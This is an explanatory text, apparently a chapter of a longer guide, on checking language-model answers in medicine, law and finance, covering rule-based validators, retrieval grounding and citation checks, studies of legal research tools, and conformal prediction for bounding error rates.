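When an answer fails a check, a system can block it, try to repair it, or send it to a person. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, tested a rule-based validator that does all three with clinical answers. If the model requests data with the wrong patient's identifier, the validator blocks the output immediately. For most other violations, it returns the answer to the model with instructions for fixing it. After two failed repairs, the case goes to a clinician.

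On 200 invented cases, the validator allowed 99.5% of the outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only 21.5% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. It blocked 30.0% of Qwen's outputs and sent 48.5% to a clinician. Few rule violations reached users, 0% with Claude and 3% with Qwen, but a clinic using Qwen would have had to handle almost four in five cases itself.

Answers that passed the rules could still be harmful. In a larger test on cases from three hospital sites, with a bigger Llama model, no rule violations reached users. An emergency physician reviewed 50 of the outputs, including 30 allowed answers, and judged 5 of those 30 potentially harmful, 2 of them catastrophically. The errors included a misread laboratory result and an unsuitable drug. The validator can check that an answer recommending urgent care contains one of 14 listed phrases, but it has no rule for interpreting laboratory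 results. Because only one physician reviewed the 30 answers, and the sample is small, the result is a rough estimate of the risk.

The physician also found that all 20 withheld outputs lacked critical information, because users received only a standard message telling them to consult their healthcare provider. Missing information can also harm patients whose provider is hard to reach.

Repairs also need limits. *FinReporting* (2026), a system for company filings, lets a language model replace a value only if that value is repairable, which usually means missing or unreadable. The model must also cite evidence in the filing, and the new value must match that evidence. Otherwise the case goes to a person.

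Without such limits, a retry can replace a good answer with a bad one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a formula for the net effect. If a validator flags *N* answers, a share *π* of the flags is right, retries fix a share *R* of the wrong answers, and they spoil a share *D* of the right ones, the number of correct answers changes by

*N*(*πR* − (1 − *π*)*D*).

In the earlier example, the validator flagged 95 harmful answers and 198 good ones. If retries fixed half of the harmful answers and made a quarter of the good ones harmful, they would remove about 48 harmful answers and create about 50. In the paper's experiment, replacing every flagged answer produced only 8 more correct answers across 1,319 questions, a gain that could be due to chance.

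### Retrying until an answer passes

Some systems keep generating answers until one passes. With an imperfect validator, this can select answers that satisfy the check without being right. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled the problem, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for it. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and the validator accepts correct answers with probability *τ* and wrong ones with probability *f*. However many attempts the system makes, the chance that it delivers a correct answer cannot exceed

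*pτ* / (*pτ* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For example, a model might answer a hard question correctly 20% of the time, and its validator might accept 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a single attempt, the system delivers a correct answer 19% of the time, a wrong one 8% of the time, and no answer the other 73%. If it retries until an answer passes, it delivers a correct answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. Retrying may be worthwhile if a wrong answer does little damage, but in medicine a wrong answer can be much worse than none.

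The result is worse when the model cannot answer the question, because every answer that passes is then wrong. With this validator, the chance of delivering a wrong answer rises from 10% after one attempt to 65% after ten. Such questions can be common: Iyengar found that a small Llama model almost never solved 44 of 128 mathematics problems. Exact checks have the same problem, because retrying until a dose is below the maximum can hide a misread note, just as constrained decoding can.

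It is therefore safer to allow only one or two retries and then involve a person. The system should also record how many attempts each answer took, since an answer that passed only after a retry deserves more suspicion than one that passed the first time.

### Two validators with the same blind spot

A second validator helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose each misses 5% of harmful answers. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, which is 25 out of 10,000 harmful answers. If they miss exactly the same answers, the pair still misses 5%, or 500 out of 10,000. If the second validator misses 40% of what the first one misses, the pair misses 2%.

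False alarms also add up. If either of two validators can block an answer, and each independently flags 2% of good answers by mistake, together they wrongly block almost 4%.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automatic judge made mistakes in the same places, so using one after the other gained little.

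On one mathematics benchmark, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote would accept them too. Adding judges can make the accepted answers less reliable if voting raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Iyengar found this drop in reliability on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

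Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models share a consistent error, a check for contradictions will not detect it. The same problem can affect the data used to test validators. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that one legal dataset labels hallucinations by whether two model answers are consistent, not by whether they are correct.

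A builder can measure what a second validator adds by running both on the same answers known to be harmful and counting those that pass both. In Basu and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 of the 165 hazards and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3, so adding Gemini to Claude would have caught at most 3 more. A check that uses different information is more likely to help. For example, comparing a drug dose with the prescription record can reveal an error that two language models reading the same text would both miss.

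## Basing answers on retrieved documents

A language model that answers from memory may give a dose from an outdated textbook or cite a court case that never existed, and the user has no source to check it against. Retrieval grounding gives the model documents from a chosen collection, and most systems also ask it to cite them. Code can check some facts about a citation exactly, but not whether the cited text supports the answer, and language models often misjudge this.

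### From a collection to a cited answer

Suppose again that a nurse asks a hospital's assistant how much of a drug to give a child. The hospital's staff must already have chosen the documents it searches, such as the drug guide and the treatment guidelines. That collection may lack the document that answers the nurse's question, or contain last year's edition of it.

Software then splits each document into passages, often of a few hundred words, which can separate a rule from its exceptions. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of an answer that cites a federal court rule for a 30-day deadline to appeal. The rule is real and on topic, but the answer is too broad because the rule's next paragraph allows 60 days when the federal government is a party. A model that receives only the first paragraph may well miss the exception.

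When the nurse asks the question, a search program picks the passages that seem most relevant. Keyword search, often with a formula called BM25, favours passages that share the question's rarer words. Embedding search uses a trained model to turn the question and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

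Either kind of search can return the wrong passage. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, asked the legal research tool Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. The tool relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term that sounds similar. When they asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge.

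The software adds the chosen passages to the model's input and tells the model to answer from them and cite them. The instruction makes a grounded answer more likely, but it doesn't block any tokens, so the model can still misread a passage or add something that no passage contains. Magesh and colleagues found both errors in Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It wrote that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant. It also described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

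If the collection lacks the answer, the model should report that. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested this with passages from court opinions that cite an earlier case. The model had to choose from a list the holding (the legal ruling) for which the court cited that case. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of these". Six language models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

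The most cautious system in the test was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It wrongly picked a holding 30% of the time, but it answered "none" to 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. Demir used mostly inexpensive language models and limited them to very little reasoning, so the strongest models may do better. Still, a builder should not assume that a model will detect a gap in the collection.

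### What code can check about a citation

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a medical citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A program can answer the first exactly. It can also check a quotation and determine whether a source is current, which is part of the third question.

The program checks that a source exists by looking up its identifier in a database and comparing the title or case name. This catches invented citations, for which courts have sanctioned lawyers. It checks a quotation by searching the source for the same characters. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces a court filing that correctly cited a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributed to it a quotation that does not appear in the opinion. A text search would have caught this.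 The program checks that a source is current by looking up whether the hospital has replaced the guideline or a later court has overruled the case. Legal publishers sell databases of later rulings, called citators, for this purpose.

All these checks depend on good records. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, some errors escaped an automated checker because it could not get the legal data or page numbers it needed. The system's response to a failed check also matters. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software had removed the flagged citation but left the sentence, which would make the claims most likely to be false the hardest to verify.

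No exact test exists for whether a passage supports a claim, so systems use a language model or a person to judge it. Verma took real citations from court opinions and legal briefs, altered some of them, and had 14 model configurations check each citation against the text of the cited document or page. When the altered citation pointed to an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it pointed to a different page of the right case, they caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept any page on the right topic. Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim, since legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

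In *Who Checks the Citations?*, a checker using GPT-5 with search tools caught 83.2% of misrepresented holdings, 52.8% of wrong page references and 95.2% of altered quotations. A program with the text of the opinions could have caught every altered quotation by comparing the two character by character. GPT-5's published scores imply that only about four in ten of its flags were right, in a test where about a quarter of the citations contained an error. That share would be even smaller in ordinary filings, where errors are rarer.

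It is even harder to establish that an answer omits no contrary authority. A program can list every later case that cites the one in the answer, but someone has to judge which of them disagree with it, and a contrary case may not cite it.

### Real citations and a wrong answer

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. The US Supreme Court set out that standard in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992 and overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Courts now apply a more lenient test, rational basis review. The tool nevertheless presented the undue burden standard as current law, citing a case called *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*.

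*Reynolds* is a real case, so a check that the case exists would pass. The opinion describes the *Casey* standard, so a quotation from that description would match word for word. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, and LexisNexis's citator showed a positive symbol beside it. Even a check that the source supports the answer could pass if it compared the answer only with that passage.

The currency check fails here because a citator flags the overruled case but not other cases that describe the outdated rule. A stricter program could also look up every case the passage mentions. It would have flagged *Casey*, but also many passages that mention an overruled case only as history, and a lawyer would have to read them.

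The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a new guideline lowers the dose of a drug for children from 15 to 10 milligrams per kilogram, but a ward handbook that repeats the old dose stays in the collection. The assistant can then give the old dose while quoting the latest edition of the handbook exactly. When the guideline changes, someone therefore has to find every document that repeats the old dose.

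### Answers made only of quotations

A system can guarantee that its quotations are exact by never letting the model write them. The software assigns a number to every passage in the collection, and the model returns only the numbers of the passages to show. The software then looks up and displays those passages, rejecting any number it did not assign. As Willison points out in *Deterministic Quoting*, the only way to be sure that a model has not altered a text is to keep the text from passing through it.

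The system formally guarantees that each displayed quotation is identical to a passage in the collection, whatever the question and whatever the model does. The quotation matches the original document only if the stored text does. If scanning software read "0.5 mg" as "5 mg", the system will display the wrong dose.

Another design lets the model write the quotation and blocks it unless the code finds an exact match in the source. This is equally sound, but it blocks some accurate quotations because a line break or hyphen differs. Programmers may then make the comparison more lenient, but a comparison that ignores punctuation, for example, would accept "15 mg" as a quotation of "1.5 mg".

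The builder also has to decide how short a quotation can be. If the model can start a quotation mid-sentence, it can shorten "Do not give to children under two" to "give to children under two", which still matches the source exactly. Showing whole sentences prevents this, and showing whole paragraphs makes the system less likely to cut off an exception.

Yeung's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a version for healthcare in which verified quotations have a blue background and the model can write other text around them. The guarantee covers only the quotations, so a reader has to notice the colour to tell which text is verified. VerbatimRAG, an open-source system discussed in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), is stricter and returns only text copied from the sources. Either system can still choose the wrong passage or leave out an important one. A quotation of *Reynolds* on the undue burden standard,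 or of the old ward handbook, would satisfy the guarantee.

A system that only quotes is also less useful. Ive and Jozsa (2026) note that some questions call for the exact wording of a document, while others require combining several sections or adapting conditional instructions to a particular case. The nurse might receive one sentence that sets 10 milligrams per kilogram and another that halves the dose for patients with kidney disease. She or a rule layer would then have to calculate the dose from both. A system that only quotes also cannot correct a mistaken assumption in a question unless a document addresses it.

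### The Stanford test of legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised that basing answers on retrieved documents would solve the problem of fabricated answers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive claimed that the method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, ran the first preregistered test of such tools, filing their questions publicly before collecting answers.

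The researchers assembled 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 and copying 40 from existing question sets. Eighty questions covered general legal research, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

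| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but Ask Practical Law AI did so mainly because it left most questions without a full answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so there were more places where they could be wrong.

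Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated responses from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more. The researchers had to infer these causes because they could see which documents each tool retrieved but not exactly what text the model received.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, objected to the first version of the study because the only Thomson Reuters product it tested was Ask Practical Law AI. A spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that the product was not meant for researching primary law and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool for that. The company had turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research but granted it after the first results came out. When tested, AI-Assisted Research hallucinated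 about twice as often as the other two tools.

Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests showed an accuracy of about 90%, which would still leave about one answer in ten wrong. It also said that the study had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask. This objection is fair, since Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use.

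In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis replied that it had promised only that every linked citation leads to a real source, not that its answers would be perfect. It can keep that promise because code can check exactly whether each linked source exists. Magesh and colleagues point out that the promise covers little, since a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would meet it.

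### Newer results in law

These rates are for products that are now old, so beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in using them. But it also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* tested other products in July 2025, on 200 legal research questions from US law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product each came from. On the questions they answered, three specialised legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources.

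These results look better than those from 2024, but the two tests are hard to compare. Vals AI's questions specified the jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of error. Vendors took part voluntarily and could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing, so the test does not show how much Westlaw or Lexis has improved.

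*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tests eight systems, built from two search methods and four language models, on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and a national civil code in French. The best system, which combined BM25 search with GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20.1% of its GDPR answers and 8.3% of its civil code answers. The worst system, which used a small Llama model, did so in 48.3% of its GDPR answers.

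Only 1.5% of the best system's claims about the GDPR were unsupported, but its answers made about 18 claims each. If errors are independent, the formula for combining extraction errors predicts at least one unsupported claim in about 24% of answers, close to the rate that Das and colleagues observed. Shortening answers would therefore reduce mistakes, as would filtering out doubtful claims to reach a target error rate.

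A newer model did not always help. With embedding search, 36.2% of GPT-5's GDPR answers contained unsupported claims, compared with 20.1% of GPT-4's. The study's figures are somewhat rough. For several systems, it reports more answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported claim, which should be impossible because contradicted claims are a type of unsupported claim.

Invented citations have become less common, though not steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave eight versions of ChatGPT's default model the same 92 legal drafting tasks. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures leave out real cases cited for something they do not support. Demir counts that kind of error in 933 of the 2,203 court matters listed in a public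 tracker.

### Medicine and finance

SourceCheckup automatically tests whether medical citations support the statements they accompany. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to test seven models on 800 questions, checking 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses contained at least one unsupported statement. These figures don't measure how often the medical advice was false, because an unsupported statement can still be true.

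An earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that SourceCheckup agreed with a consensus of three physicians 88% of the time. Nearly half of the responses from GPT-4 with search were not fully supported by the sources they cited, so GPT-4o was not clearly better by this measure.

Newer medical studies measure different things. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that only 49.34% of the citations for orthopaedic guidelines had fully correct bibliographic details. It did not test whether the sources supported the recommendations, and a single medical student graded each response, counting small typographical slips as errors. Ren's rate of about 3% for the midwives' assistant is more encouraging, but that model had received the correct guideline passages, so finding the right passage may now be a bigger problem in medicine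 than reading it.

Limiting a model to trusted sources does not necessarily improve its answers. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a *Nature Medicine* study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that draw only on clinical sources. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and serious methodological errors. Vals AI's legal results also showed little difference in accuracy between specialised tools and a general chatbot, so a buyer has some reason to test both types.

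In finance, *FinGround* (2026) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of questions about company filings. That figure is too old to describe current systems, and it counts refusals, which a bank might welcome, together with wrong answers. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, write that financial answers still contradict the documents retrieved for them. They split each answer into small facts during training and rewarded the model for the correct ones, which improved results on two financial datasets.

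A bank can learn more about its error rate by testing search and answering separately. *FinGround* gives every system it compares the same retrieved passages, so no system can score higher on checking because it searched better. The bank could do the same with its own filings, then count how often its search program finds the right passage.

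## Putting a statistical bound on the errors that remain

Retrieval, solvers and validators all leave some errors. If future cases resemble the tested ones, statistics can turn a measured error rate into a bound on future errors. A method called conformal prediction can also adjust a system to meet a chosen error rate, usually by making it delete doubtful claims or decline to answer.

### What a clean test proves

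If experts check 300 of an assistant's answers and find no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. An assistant that gets one in 200 answers wrong on average would pass this test 22% of the time.

If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. For a large test the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

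It therefore takes 299 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The insulin assistant in the earlier example had to extract each fact correctly about 99.98% of the time. Showing that it does would take about 15,000 correct extractions in a row.

Every error raises the bound, or the number of cases needed to reach the same bound.

| Errors found | Upper bound from 300 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
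|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 773 |

A system with a true error rate of 0.1%, ten times better than the 1% target, still has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 299 cases. A builder may therefore want a larger test that allows for a few errors. The tester has to fix the size in advance, because stopping as soon as the numbers look good will give a bound that is too low. Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. If a company tests five versions of its system, each with a true error rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass the 299-case test.

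Expert grading is slow. If a clinician or lawyer needs ten minutes per case, 299 cases take 50 hours and 2,995 take about 500, or three months of full-time work. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), radiologists had 293 chest X-ray studies to grade, with ten generated reports for each, and completed 97 studies in the time allotted. Bounding how often a validator misses harmful answers takes even longer, because only harmful answers count as cases. If 1% of answers are harmful, experts would have to grade about 30,000 answers to find 299 harmful ones.

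### How conformal prediction sets a threshold

Conformal prediction needs a score for each possible answer, where a higher score means a worse fit, and a calibration set of past cases with known right answers. Suppose a model suggests billing codes for clinic notes and gives each code a probability. The score of a code can be one minus its probability. A specialist supplies the right code for each of *n* past notes, and the builder records the scores of those codes.

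The builder then chooses an error rate *α*, sorts the *n* scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score in position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 500 notes and an error rate of 5%, 501 × 0.95 is 475.95, so the threshold is the 476th smallest score. If that score is 0.92, the system lists every code with a score of 0.92 or less for each new note, which means every code with a probability of at least 8%. The right code will be on the list at least 95% of the time. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), a study of medical multiple-choice questions, uses such lists with a target of 90%.

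The proof assumes only that the 500 old notes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 501 cases is equally likely. Leaving ties aside, the new note's right code is then equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking of scores. The code is on the list if it takes one of the first 476 places, which happens with probability 476/501, or 95.01%. This guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces longer lists.

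The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future notes. With any one set of 500, the true rate will usually be between 93% and 97%, and it varies more with smaller sets. With fewer than 19 cases, *k* is larger than *n*, so no threshold exists for a 95% target.

Conformal risk control is a variant for errors that can be partial, such as the share of a record's fields that are wrong. It adds one imaginary worst-case record to the calibration set, then picks the loosest threshold that keeps the average loss at or below *α*. With 500 real records and a 5% limit, the average loss on the real records must be 4.81% or lower. The method works for losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter.

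### Removing doubtful claims

A list of every acceptable paragraph would be far too long to use. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead proposes deleting the least certain parts of an answer until the rest is probably all correct. A language model splits the answer into claims, and each claim gets a confidence score. In the version that worked best, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question, and a claim's score was the number of those answers that contained it.

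Suppose a calibration answer about the drug lisinopril contains four claims.

| Claim | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| It treats high blood pressure | 0.9 | Yes |
| People usually take it once a day | 0.8 | Yes |
| It is safe in pregnancy | 0.6 | No |
| It can cause a dry cough | 0.4 | Yes |

To remove the false claim, a filter has to delete every claim with a confidence of 0.6 or less, including the correct claim about the cough. The builder records 0.6 for this answer, then finds the cutoff that removes every false claim from each of the other answers in the calibration set, recording zero where no claim is false. With 500 answers and a 95% target, the threshold is again the 476th smallest of these numbers. If the threshold is 0.85, the system deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.85 or less from each new answer. The probability that all the remaining claims in an answer are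 correct is at least 95%. An answer with no claims left counts as correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three datasets and graded the claims themselves, because they had found extensive errors in earlier grading by crowd workers. For short biographies, the method raised the share of GPT-4's answers without a false claim from less than a third to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 points and removed a quarter of the claims. The guarantee held on average, but results from individual calibration sets had a standard deviation of about 9 points, which is unsurprising with so few questions.

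### How much of an answer survives

Filtering removes a larger share of the claims in medical answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions with a 90% target. On average, the filter kept 24% of the claims with Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring method and 39% with a learned combination of four scores. In one example, it deleted almost all of an answer about how often people need the shingles vaccine.

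Cherian and colleagues relax the target for each question until about 70% of the claims survive, then tell the user the resulting probability that the answer contains no false claim. The shingles answer kept almost all its claims, with a probability of 63%. These probabilities were accurate on average, and showing them is more honest than hiding them. But a clinic can hardly give patients answers like this one, which had a 37% chance of containing a false claim.

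In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) object to adjustable targets in high-stakes work for a similar reason. They keep the target fixed and improve the scores by combining three language models' judgments. On a set of medical questions, all three methods in the table met their targets on average, but they kept very different shares of the claims.

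| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues, fixed target | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

Better scores help, but at the 95% target even the best method deleted 70% of what the model wrote. The deleted claims may include a warning the patient needed. *CARE* (2026) addresses part of this problem for medical summaries by flagging possible omissions as well as sentences that may be fabricated.

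Retrieval does not remove the trade-off. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) filtered answers from two small models that searched Wikipedia up to three times per question. Without filtering, the retrieved text fully supported 56–76% of answers, depending on the model and dataset. Filtering to a 95% target raised the share to 96–97%, but only 4–31% of the claims survived, and 49–90% of the answers were empty.

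Those empty answers count as fully supported. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini left only 9.7% of answers non-empty, and 72% of these were fully supported, which is within the range for unfiltered answers. The small calibration sets explain part of the loss. With 30 cases and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the worst calibration answer sets the threshold for all answers. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman, 2026) found the same trade-off with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which decided when to stop searching.

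The same approach can limit errors in the facts that a rule layer receives. Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, set a 10% limit on the share of accepted facts that are wrong. To meet it on radiology reports, they had to reject 19.6% of the facts that Llama 4 Maverick extracted and 59.3% of those that GPT-4.1 extracted. On official drug labels, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's extractions were correct, so a 10% limit would require no rejections. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a threshold set on one kind of document will suit another.

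### Declining to answer

A simpler system returns either the whole answer or none of it. Its builder has to decide which error rate to limit. Suppose the system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and 40 of those answers are wrong. The error rate is 4% across all questions but 40% across the answers given, and the second rate matters more to a doctor who has an answer in front of her. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier method limits the error rate across all questions. It targets the rate across the answers given instead, as does *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026).

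A builder can work out the least a system must abstain before choosing a method. Suppose a model gets a share *μ* of all cases wrong, and the builder wants at most a share *α* of the released answers to be wrong. Even a perfect filter, which withholds only wrong answers, has to withhold at least

(*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

of all cases. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this formula to the task of finding names in news articles. With a 10% target, a large model with a 24% error rate must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases, and a small one with a 42% error rate on at least 35.6%.

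Real filters also withhold some correct answers, so they abstain more than this. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, and the most successful of three methods could certify only 80 of them at strict targets. The six open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and their error rates were often far above the target. A stronger model would be certified more often, so improving the model may strengthen the guarantee more than improving the statistics.

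There is little evidence on how well any of this works in law. *LabourCrew* (2026), which presents a labour-law system, reports that nobody had yet applied such calibration in law. Suitable data are also scarce. Demir notes that almost all legal datasets include the correct answer among the options and treat every error as equally serious, so a firm could not use them to calibrate a system that should abstain when the right authority is missing. Demir also cites a study of twenty datasets outside law in which extra training in reasoning sometimes made models worse at abstaining.

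### An average is not a promise to each patient

Suppose a clinic's assistant gives fully correct answers to 97% of its English-speaking patients and 77% of the others. If nine in ten patients speak English, the overall rate is 95%. That meets the clinic's target, but 23% of the patients who don't speak English receive an answer with an error.

Noh and colleagues found a milder version of this in medical answers. With one threshold for all questions and an 80% target, the filtered answers were fully correct for 84% of the questions with a low risk of false claims, but only 73% of those with a high risk.

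Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, found a similar pattern in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease made without a language model. Each forecast came with a range meant to contain the patient's later test results. In 57 of 68 checks, the ranges contained the highest-risk group's results less often than the target rate, even though the overall average met it. The gap averaged 6.1 percentage points for groups defined by genetic risk or severity of illness. It averaged zero for groups defined by age, sex, education or race, though some of these groups fell short.

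The usual repair is to calibrate each group separately, so that each has its own threshold and the guarantee holds within it. This brought Noh and colleagues' high-risk questions up to the 80% target, with 64% of the claims kept, compared with 71% overall. In Cherian and colleagues' tests, biographies of people with little-read Wikipedia pages lost more claims than those of famous people. Patients with rare diseases would probably get shorter answers for the same reason.

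Calibrating each group separately requires at least 19 cases per group for a 95% target and 99 for a 99% target. Zhong and colleagues had data on few patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. When they calibrated this group separately with a 95% target, the ranges covered only 58% of its visits. Pooling data more efficiently and setting a minimum width brought coverage up to the target for nearly every high-risk group, but made some ranges about twice as wide.

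*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that group checks depend heavily on which groups are chosen and on having enough data in each. A clinic that checks results by age and sex may never notice a problem with patients who need an interpreter. Making the groups smaller does not lead to a guarantee for each patient, because an exact guarantee for every case is impossible without further assumptions, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) explains.

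### What the graders counted as correct

A conformal guarantee covers only what the calibration labels measure. Expert grading is expensive, so researchers often use a program or a language model instead. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade the medical claims against reference answers, most of which a language model had also written. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to write each answer and to grade its claims. Their 95% target therefore applies to the model's grades of its own claims, and those grades may well mark false claims as correct.

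Kontogeorgis and colleagues measured how much this matters for chest X-ray reports. Radiologists checked each of 970 generated reports against the images for clinically important errors. The researchers compared these judgments with a score based on CheXbert, a program that extracts findings from reports. The score measures how well the findings in a generated report match those in the original. Earlier conformal systems had used it to define an acceptable report, but it showed no positive correlation with the radiologists' judgments. The best automatic measure, GREEN, had a correlation of 0.70. It was designed to count clinically significant errors and discount trivial ones.

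One reason for the mismatch is that the original reports were unreliable. The radiologists judged 30 of the 97 unacceptable. A generated report loses points for correctly mentioning something the original left out. CheXbert also gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as an invented minor change in a bone.

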